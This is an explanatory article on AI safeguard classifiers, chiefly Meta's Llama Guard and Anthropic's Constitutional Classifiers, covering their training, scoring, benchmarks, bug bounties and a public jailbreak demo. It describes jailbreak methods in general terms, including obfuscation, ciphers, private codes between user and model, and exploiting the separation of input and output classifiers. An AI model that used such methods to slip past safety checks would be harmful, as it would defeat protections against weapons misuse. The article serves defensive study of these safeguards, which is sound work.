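# Safeguard classifiers against jailbreaks: Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers

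## What a safeguard classifier does, and how Llama Guard works

A safeguard classifier is a model that scores messages to or from a chatbot for harm, so that the surrounding system can block the harmful ones. Developers train the large language models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, but those refusals are unreliable, so many developers add a classifier. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. It also released the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so anyone can download and run it, and researchers still compare newer classifiers against it. In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a proprietary system aimed at one especially damaging kind of attack.

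How reliably a model refuses harmful requests depends a good deal on their wording. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and sampled eight answers to each. The model complied at least once with 60 of them. Karne then produced three versions of each request with the same aim, and the number the model complied with at least once ranged from 12 to 340 depending on the wording.

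Suppose a cooking site runs a chatbot for families with allergies and wants it never to give a recipe containing peanuts. The chatbot is the guarded model. If a user asks directly for a satay sauce recipe, it declines. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the recipe anyway. One jailbreak may work for satay but fail for peanut brittle. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain, which here means nearly all peanut recipes. It is more serious because a user who has one doesn't need to find a new trick for each question.

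The site can use a classifier to score the user's message before the guarded model answers (input classification) or to score the answer (output classification). According to Meta's model card for the latest Llama Guard, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, an input filter catches harmful requests early, while an output filter gives the guarded model a chance to respond to them well. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more.

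The classifier returns a score, and the site blocks anything that scores above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a mother asks what she can use instead of peanuts in satay sauce. Her message mentions both peanuts and satay, and the classifier gives it 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. She gets her answer if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.3 the system refuses her request, which is an over-refusal, or false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, and reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

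### From prompt to score

In 2023 a developer who wanted such a filter could use one from social media moderation, such as the Perspective API for toxic comments or OpenAI's moderation tool. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes these tools on four grounds. They did not separate what a user asks for from what an assistant provides, each enforced one fixed policy, developers could not retrain them because they were available only through a programming interface (API), and they ran on small models.

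Llama Guard instead uses a language model as the classifier and gives it the policy as text. Its prompt has four parts. The first specifies whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's. The second contains the guidelines, a numbered list of forbidden categories with a plain description of each. The third is the conversation. The fourth specifies the output format, which is the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In the first version, a code was a letter and a number, such as O3.

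The policy is only text, so the cooking site can write its own. Its guidelines might contain a single category, O1, "Peanut recipes", with a note that advice on avoiding peanuts is fine. To check the mother's question, the site names the user as the party to judge and includes only her message. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires leaving out the assistant's reply when the classifier judges the user. It requires both messages when the classifier judges the reply, because the question provides context.

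Llama Guard then begins to write, and everything needed for the decision sits in its first token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Before choosing a token, a language model assigns a raw number to each candidate and converts these numbers into probabilities. Write u for the number on "unsafe" and s for the number on "safe". If practically all the probability falls on those two words, the score is

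p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s).

Suppose u is 0.6 lower than s for the mother's question. The score is then 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the site passes the question to the guarded model, which suggests sunflower seed butter. The site then runs Llama Guard on the reply, with the question above it. This time u is 3 lower than s, so the score is about 0.05 and the site sends the reply. If the guarded model had mistakenly suggested a real peanut sauce, u might have been 4 higher than s. The score would then be about 0.98, the second line of Llama Guard's output would read O1, and the site would withhold the reply.

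When Llama Guard writes the more likely of "safe" and "unsafe", it is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. A developer who wants a different balance between false alarms and missed harmful content can instead compare the probability of "unsafe" with their own threshold. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes this use for the third version of Llama Guard.

### The training data

Meta's own policy in 2023 had six categories. Inan and colleagues counted the labelled examples in each:

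| Category | What it covers | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | Encouraging or helping violence; slurs; advocating discrimination | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Sexual Content | Urging someone to specific sex acts; erotic text | 283 | 347 |
| Criminal Planning | Crimes that fit no other category, such as arson or theft | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | Illegally getting, making or using guns, explosives, biological agents or chemical weapons | 166 | 222 |
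| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Illegally producing, transferring or using drugs, tobacco, alcohol or cannabis | 566 | 581 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | Encouraging or enabling self-harm; answering a person at risk with anything but links to health resources | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | None of the above | 7,228 | 6,550 |

The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot answers for harmlessness. Meta's researchers kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses) then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and gave it a category. The researchers randomly split the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs, using three quarters for training and one quarter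 for testing.

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, chosen to keep running costs down. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task, took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors. This was about one pass over some 10,500 examples, a very small training job for a language model.

If Llama Guard had always seen the same six categories in training, it could have memorised what Meta counts as unsafe and ignored the guidelines in the prompt. The cooking site's peanut rule would then have no effect. To prevent this, the researchers varied the guidelines from example to example. Sometimes they removed a random number of the categories that the example did not violate and kept the label. Sometimes they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". A question about buying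 illegal drugs was therefore labelled unsafe when the list included drugs and safe when it did not, so the model had to use the list to get both right. The researchers also shuffled the category numbers so that no number always referred to the same kind of harm.

A developer with a different policy has three options. The easiest is to replace the category names and descriptions in the prompt. The second is to add two to four examples per category to the prompt, including harmless ones that look harmful, which usually helps. The third is to fine-tune the model again on examples labelled under the new policy.

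### The 2023 results

Inan and colleagues evaluated Llama Guard using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. Plotting precision against recall at every score threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes how well the scores rank unsafe items above safe ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, while random scores get roughly the share of unsafe items in the test, which is about 0.48 for the prompts in Meta's dataset.

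| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's wide lead in the first two rows is partly due to Meta's red team labelling that test under Meta's own policy. Neither rival had a category for weapons, so they scored 0.035 and 0.054 on weapons prompts, against Llama Guard's 0.798. On OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's classifier narrowly beat Llama Guard. ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 real exchanges between users and chatbots, is a more neutral test because none of the three had trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest there, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

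The evidence that Llama Guard can switch policies is stronger than the evidence from its headline scores. On OpenAI's dataset, it scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the researchers also added examples. The last score was higher than that of OpenAI's own tool. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard fine-tuned on a fifth of the training data matched a plain Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

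AUPRC doesn't measure how a classifier performs at the specific threshold a developer sets. Inan and colleagues report that at a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard has a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864 on Meta's prompts. Given the dataset's mix of safe and unsafe prompts, this means it flags about 11% of the safe ones. Many of those are probably harder to tell from unsafe prompts than everyday traffic is, so a deployed system would likely flag a smaller share of safe prompts.

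### What the design leaves open

Only 166 of the prompts, just over 1%, concern weapons, a category that ranges from handguns to biological agents. Llama Guard therefore learned very little about the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) questions that later systems prioritize.

Llama Guard's training also did little to prepare it for disguised requests. The augmentation described in the paper changes the policy text but not the conversation, so it doesn't teach the model that a request stays the same when a user garbles its spelling or disguises it in some other way. Newer open guards do train for this. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) applies eight kinds of obfuscation to both harmful and harmless examples, so that odd-looking text is no clue to the label. Inan and colleagues also concede that, because Llama Guard is a language model, instructions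 in an attacker's text may alter its verdict. All of its fine-tuning data was in English.

Running Llama Guard is optional. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) recounts that Meta, in its model card materials, advises developers to deploy its models inside a wider system with guardrails such as Llama Guard. Someone who downloads an open Llama model to misuse it can leave Llama Guard out, and someone who wants to attack a site that runs it can first practice on their own copy with the same weights.

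### Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4

Meta has replaced the 2023 model three times. *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024), a model host's page, dates the second version to April 17, 2024. That version runs on Llama 3 8B and has 11 categories, which follow a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons. The third version runs on Llama 3.1 8B, has 14 categories, and covers eight languages. To reduce false positives, Meta added harmless prompts that language models tend to reject to its training data. On Meta's English test of responses, the false positive rate (the share of safe items that a classifier flags) fell from 8.1% to 4.0%. Meta still warned developers that adding the classifier might increase refusals of benign prompts.

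Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and judges both text and images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a model that passes each token through one shared sub-network, called an expert, and a few of many specialised experts. The engineers removed the specialised experts, kept the shared one, and fine-tuned the resulting model. Meta's documentation lists Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model.

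On Meta's English test, it flags 69% of unsafe responses and 11% of safe ones. According to the card, that false positive rate is three points lower than Llama Guard 3's, so Llama Guard 3 must have scored about 14% on this test, compared with the 4.0% reported in its own card. The two figures differ because the test sets differ, so these percentages depend on the test set as well as the model.

### How it compares with other open guards

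Researchers outside Meta have mostly found Llama Guard 4 no better than its predecessor and well behind newer competitors. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on the same prompts, responses and reasoning traces, and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On English prompts, Llama Guard 4 scored 69 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 scored 73, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B scored 87 and PolyGuard-8B scored 91. The original Llama Guard, from 2023, scored 40. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 again scored slightly below Llama Guard 3, and it caught only 53% of harmful responses. The gap with competitors is wider when prompts include images. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), which reads the guarded model's internal activity instead of running a separate model, has an average F1 of 74.1, against 47.4 for Llama Guard 4.

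F1 blends two failures that a developer will want to see apart, missed attacks and over-refusals. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), *BabelSafe* (2026) and Oblakov and colleagues report them separately:

| Test | Llama Guard 4: missed / wrongly flagged | Another guard: missed / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected in the wild, plus a harmless set (*GuardrailAgent*) | 46% / 0.1% | The paper's own system: 12.5% / 1.6% |
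| Multilingual queries built from regional AI rules (*BabelSafe*) | 70% / 4% | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B: 6% / 27% |
| Harder versions of those queries (*BabelSafe*) | 84% / 1% | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B: 28% / 0% |
| Russian requests, plain (Oblakov and colleagues) | 38% / 7% | Qwen3Guard 8B: 8% / 3% |
| Russian requests, obfuscated (Oblakov and colleagues) | 16% / 24% | Qwen3Guard 8B: 15% / 5% |

In most rows, Llama Guard 4 flags few harmless requests but misses many harmful ones. In the last row, where the text looks garbled, it catches far more harmful requests but also flags a quarter of the harmless ones, which suggests that it is reacting to the garbling itself.

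Some of these comparisons are unfair to Meta. All three teams were presenting their own guards, and Llama Guard 3 and 4 don't officially support Russian. In *BabelSafe*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy much as Llama Guard does, received the relevant rule with each query. But Wu and colleagues had no guard to promote, and their ranking supports the same conclusion.

Smaller versions can instead flag too many harmless requests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of ordinary clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. On the *BabelSafe* queries, the same small Llama Guard model did no better than chance, flagging about 46% of both harmful and harmless items.

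Some newer guards let the developer choose how strict the guard is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a class between safe and unsafe for controversial content, which a strict mode treats as unsafe and a loose mode treats as safe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes guards built around a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and reports that the small input guard misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones.

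All of these tests give a guard credit for catching requests that the guarded model would have refused anyway. Karne counted only requests that the model answers. He set four open guards so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts, then tested them on 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded most bluntly but answered when worded another way. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of them. The best of the four, a larger gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. When he loosened the thresholds until the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts, they still missed more than a third of the 344. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on several wordings of each request, both harmful and harmless, raised its recall on requests the model answers from 0.24 to 0.89.

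## How Constitutional Classifiers are trained and stop an answer midway

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using its Claude models to make CBRN weapons, a much narrower job than Llama Guard's. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks because of what a non-expert would need from a chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions. The answers must be reliable, since a novice can't tell a correct procedure from a wrong one. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. The help must also be detailed and specific, not general knowledge.

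Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that an attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. In the report, Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure whether a shorter exchange could be enough and that its protection against shorter exchanges is weaker. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent, although they often do.

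Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why a long chain of questions favours the defender. Suppose a process has 50 steps, and a novice completes each one with probability 0.95 given full detail but only 0.5 given half the detail. With full detail throughout, the chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the safeguards let full detail through at 60% of the steps and half the detail at the rest, the average chance per step drops to 0.77, and the chance of finishing drops to 0.77^50, or about two in a million. The researchers took the 60% from the best attacker in their bug bounty. They offer this only as an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and a novice who goes wrong can ask again.

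### The constitution and the training data

The classifiers' constitution covers only what to block and what to allow, unlike *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic's web summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they used for chemical weapons. The forbidden part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading controls on such chemicals. The permitted part is much longer and includes harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and harmless topics unrelated to chemistry, such as workout plans. It also includes phishing scams, counterfeit money and ransomware, because these classifiers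 are meant to block only chemical weapons content, and Claude's own training has to deal with other crimes. A few permitted entries use words from the forbidden part, for example "developing release systems for a computer program", presumably so that the classifiers don't learn to react to the words alone.

The researchers generate the training examples from this list. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to help but not to refuse, writes questions across all the categories and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers then change the form of the examples but keep their meaning by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, varying the developer's standing instructions, and combining several of these changes. A disguised request keeps the label of the plain one, so the classifier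 learns to treat the two alike, which Llama Guard was not trained to do in 2023.

Because a model writes the examples, Anthropic can generate as many as it wants on a rare subject, whereas Meta's team had few about weapons. Changing the policy is slower, though, because a new constitution requires generating new data and retraining the classifiers, while a developer can give Llama Guard a new rule by editing its prompt.

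Automated red teaming can add harder examples. A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlines a long conversation that might work as an attack, and then fills in the outline. At first, many attacks counted as successful didn't get an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question asked directly. They balanced these with a nearly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and innocent questions together made up less than 2% of the training data.

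The last part of the training data is a fixed pool of harmless material, including questions that a contractor wrote. To test whether this pool was enough to teach a classifier what harmless text looks like, Sharma and colleagues kept it but retrained without the examples generated from the permitted list. Robustness was over 40% higher with those examples than without them. Removing any one of the three kinds of permitted content also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

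Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. The cooking site from earlier, for example, might tolerate refusing one harmless question in a hundred. If its classifier has never learned that questions about peanut allergies are fine, it may score many of them at 0.7. The site then has to set its threshold above 0.7, and every disguised peanut recipe that scores 0.6 gets through. Training the classifier to score the allergy questions at 0.2 lets the site lower the threshold and catch those recipes.

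### The two classifiers

The input classifier reads the whole prompt before Claude answers. It works much like Llama Guard, except that its template ends in an unfinished sentence, which the model completes with the verdict. The researchers also trained it to block attempts to set up a code between the user and Claude, whatever the code is for. The output classifier reads only the answer, which can look harmless if it is in a private code that the prompt explains. Attackers later exploited this separation between the two classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier.

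Llama Guard waits for a complete reply before classifying it, but chatbots show an answer while they are still generating it. A site that checks only finished answers must either make the user wait or, as *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out, show harmful text and withdraw it afterwards. Anthropic's output classifier instead estimates, at every token, the probability that the full answer will be harmful, given the part generated so far. The system stops the answer as soon as one of these scores passes the threshold.

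To get a score at each token, Sharma and colleagues added a value head to the language model, a small layer that turns the model's internal activations at a token into a single number, z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts z into a probability. In a side-by-side test, predicting a verdict in words worked better than a value head for both classifiers, though the gap was larger for the input classifier. They still used a value head for the output classifier because it makes streaming simpler.

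### The loss, and why it uses a running maximum

Training adjusts the output classifier to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + BCE(y, p_1) + BCE(y, p_2) + … + BCE(y, p_T).

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_k is the predicted probability of harm after k tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. It acts as a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting the labels too narrowly.

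The system can't take back a decision to stop, so one high score in the middle of a harmless answer is enough to stop it, even if the later scores would have been low. The loss reflects this if p_k is the highest score so far (the running maximum) rather than the score at token k, σ(z_k).

Suppose the cooking site uses such a classifier, only partly trained, with a threshold of 0.5. The guarded model writes two answers, one harmless and one a peanut recipe. The scores in this example are invented.

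| Harmless answer | Score | Highest so far | Peanut recipe | Score | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0.05 | 0.05 | Blend | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | the | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| peanuts | 0.60 | 0.60 | peanuts | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| and | 0.20 | 0.60 | with | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| use | 0.10 | 0.60 | coconut | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| tahini | 0.05 | 0.60 | milk | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The site stops both answers at "peanuts", which is correct for the recipe but a false alarm for the tip about tahini. The cross-entropy terms for the harmless answer add up to 1.40 if the loss uses the plain scores, but to 3.77 if it uses the running maximum, because the mistake at "peanuts" then counts again at each of the three tokens after it. Training with the running maximum therefore corrects that false alarm much more strongly. Once the score at "peanuts" in the harmless answer falls below 0.5, the user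 gets the whole tip.

The running maximum has a drawback, which is that only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. In the example, "and", "use" and "tahini" would teach the classifier nothing about their own scores. Early in training, when the scores mean little, this can make learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two choices:

p_k = (1 − ω) · σ(z_k) + ω · max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_k)).

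The weight ω starts at 0, so every token gets its own correction at first. It rises steadily and reaches 1 when training is three quarters complete. From then on, only the running maximum counts.

A weakness of this method is that every token gets the label of the full answer, even in the harmless opening of a harmful one. If "Here is a sauce" begins one peanut recipe and one safe recipe, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for those words towards 0.5, as Cunningham and colleagues note. For a later kind of classifier, they changed the loss to give most weight to tokens with high scores, so a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss. *From Judgment to Interference* used a more laborious approach, training a streaming monitor on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels for individual tokens.

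An output classifier can also stop an answer too late, after harmful information has already appeared. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. When only the output classifier had flagged an answer, they cut it at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. 117 of these shortened answers (1.17% of all attempts) already contained harmful information.

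### A prototype and a cheaper version

The best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers come from two different systems that people often confuse. The first is a prototype for CBRN topics in general, which human attackers spent thousands of hours trying to break. It refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The second covers only chemical weapons and takes less compute to run. It has a longer list of permitted content and was trained on more data, with text disguised in more ways.

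| | CBRN prototype | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
| Automated red teaming in the training data | Yes | No |
| Main test | Human attackers in a bug bounty | Automatically generated attacks |
| Detail an attack had to obtain | Half of a typical helpful-only answer | A quarter |

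The researchers left automated red teaming out of the chemical-weapons version because its "benign" questions were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the boundary between allowed and forbidden content less clear. They also built the classifiers from the version of Haiku that existed before any chatbot training. Starting from the finished chatbot gave worse classifiers, probably because it had already learned a broader idea of what counts as harmful.

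Anthropic first deployed a different system from these two, in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

### The automated test

For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts around ten forbidden questions. They combined techniques from published research and their own red teaming with changes to the text, such as ciphers and translation. They threw out any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. They built a held-out set of 5,681 prompts using only techniques and text changes that they had kept out of the training data.

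Rubric grading determined which attacks succeeded. To make each question's rubric, a language model read five helpful-only answers and grouped the specific details they tended to share into topics. A grader then translated the attacked system's answer into plain English if necessary and counted the topics it covered. If helpful-only answers covered 8 of a rubric's 12 topics on average, an attack had to cover at least 2 to succeed, and a final model had to agree that the answer addressed the question. The bug bounty would have required 4, so the automated test is harder for the defence to pass. However, Sharma and colleagues found that rubrics sometimes fail to distinguish general chemistry from instructions someone could act on.

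Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic reports that 4.4% succeeded with them, and that no single way of transforming the text got answers to all ten questions. This is a large improvement, but the attacks were a fixed set, whereas a person who gets blocked can change the prompt and try again. The researchers also chose the two thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should.

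An alternative to training a classifier is to prompt an existing model to judge. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first with instructions alone, then with reasoning before the verdict, and then with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than all three, although they were based on a smaller model. Adding examples helped but made the prompt longer, and prompted classifiers can't easily score an answer as it is being written. Anthropic still uses prompted classifiers for finished answers. In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues, in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, used a strong one as the point of comparison for a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations after responding.

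Among classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and the larger input classifiers' performance dropped less on unfamiliar techniques. Training on more data also helped, as did, in general, training on more kinds of disguise. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out attacks often garbled Claude's answers, and that garbled answers look more suspicious.

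### What each layer adds

To see how much each part of the defence contributes, the researchers returned to the CBRN prototype and ran a random 10% of the bug bounty prompts against four set-ups. They counted an attack as successful if it got half the detail of a helpful-only answer.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Claude with its usual refusal training | about 14% |
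| The same, plus the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, plus both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference here, and most of the protection came from the input classifier. This result probably understates how much refusal training helps in everyday use, because the people who wrote these prompts were already trying to get past it. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the jailbreaks that the input classifier missed. A later CBRN version, which used Haiku and the improved training method, did even better on the same prompts, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

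Attacks on Claude without classifiers succeeded 86% of the time in the automated test but only 14% of the time with the bug bounty prompts, mainly because the prompts were chosen differently. For the automated test, the researchers had discarded every prompt that didn't work on a helpful-only model. They didn't filter the bounty sample this way, and it included many prompts in which participants had softened or changed the question to slip past the classifiers. Even a model that never refuses gives few of the expected details when the question has been changed, which is why the helpful-only model itself reached only 16%. The bounty's higher bar for detail probably lowered the success rate further. Relative to its own baseline, each classifier system reduced successful attacks by a similar proportion, about 95% in the automated test and about 96% on the bounty prompts.

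## The bug bounty, the public demo and the redesign that followed

Anthropic also paid people to attack its systems, since people can adapt when the classifiers block them. It started with a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find) for the CBRN prototype, run through the security company HackerOne. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, most of whom had jailbreaking experience. Over two months, 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

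Participants received ten questions about CBRN weapons and a description of the defence, and had to find one strategy that got answers to all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions were answered. An answer counted if its rubric score was at least half that of an average answer from a helpful-only model. Participants then learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

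None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers at least as detailed as a helpful-only model's, no report had more than five, and the best participant had six across all their reports. The choice of questions mattered a lot, since only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question and more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

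Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" of red teaming is the low end of an estimate. The researchers had logs of queries but no record of working time, so they divided the two months into equal intervals and added up those in which a participant sent at least one query. With ten-minute intervals, someone who sent queries at 2:01, 2:04 and 2:25 would be credited with 20 minutes. The researchers chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If participants overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

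Active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, which is less than a working week. The bounty therefore shows that many people failed with about that much effort, but it is weaker evidence about someone who keeps trying for months.

### What the partial successes were worth

In many of the highest-scoring reports, participants exploited the grading. They reworded a question until it sounded innocent, or got Claude to write at great length, and the long, general answers happened to cover many rubric topics. On the cooking site, a long essay on sauces might score well on a rubric for peanut sauce by mentioning blending, coconut milk and simmering, without explaining how to make the sauce. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and judged them much less useful than answers from a helpful-only model. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that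 ask openly for harmful content and work on unguarded models.

The grading may also have hidden how much detail the attackers could have obtained. They were paid once their answers contained half the detail, so they had little reason to look for more. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, and a system that strict is harder to break than one people would use.

One report did look like a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had connected the output classifier to Claude, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count it against the classifiers, which had flagged the content correctly. An attacker can benefit from either kind of failure, so the bounty is better evidence about the classifiers than about the system around them.

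The best participant's six out of ten is the 60% in the researchers' 50-step calculation, in which the classifiers cut a novice's chance of finishing from about 8% to about two in a million. This reduction, by a factor of about 36,000, depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that the attacker has a 60% chance of finding a strategy that works at every step, and otherwise gets half the detail throughout. With the same odds per step as before (0.95 with full detail, 0.5 with half), the chance of finishing is then

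0.6 × 0.95^50 + 0.4 × 0.5^50,

or about 4.6%, so the classifiers don't even halve the risk. This second case is closer to what a universal jailbreak does, since one strategy unlocks nearly all the questions together.

The classifiers also help less if a novice can retry. With three independent tries at each step, and the same level of detail each time, the chance of finishing is about 8% with classifiers and 99% without them. That is still a large reduction, by a factor of 13. Real retries take time and materials, so the true effect could be larger, but the 36,000 figure isn't an estimate of it.

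### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions, one per level, and an automated grader judged the answers. Anthropic's web summary gives totals of 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Exactly 339 people passed the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out those who never did.

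Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed them on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged the team's jailbreak universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The remaining two entrants didn't meet its criteria for a universal jailbreak. On the third day, Anthropic had announced $10,000 for the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. It added prizes for the two entrants who won neither, and paid $55,000 in total.

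Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier to beat than a deployed system would be. The first is that participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The lack of a grader is a serious obstacle for a novice who needs to trust the answer, but less of an obstacle to finding a jailbreak, because anyone can see whether the system has blocked a reply.

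The second reason is that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifiers once it found a weakness. This is the more convincing reason, since even the winners needed days, but it applies only if Anthropic records the flagged attempts and someone reviews them. The demo was also short. The system held for five days, but Anthropic's own threat model assumes an attacker who works for weeks or months.

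In January 2026, Anthropic wrote in the post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that people had found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers in "a bug bounty program". Participants in the original bounty had found none, so Anthropic probably meant the demo, which also offered prizes through HackerOne. The paper published alongside the post reports four more from a later bounty.

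### Reading both sides of the conversation

That later bounty tested a newer version of the separate input and output classifiers. Each classifier read only one side of the conversation, and the attackers who beat them did so by disguising their meaning. Disguising an exchange usually makes the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. A novice who needs dozens of correct answers in a row would struggle at either level. The researchers were more worried by the gap between the two attacks, which suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

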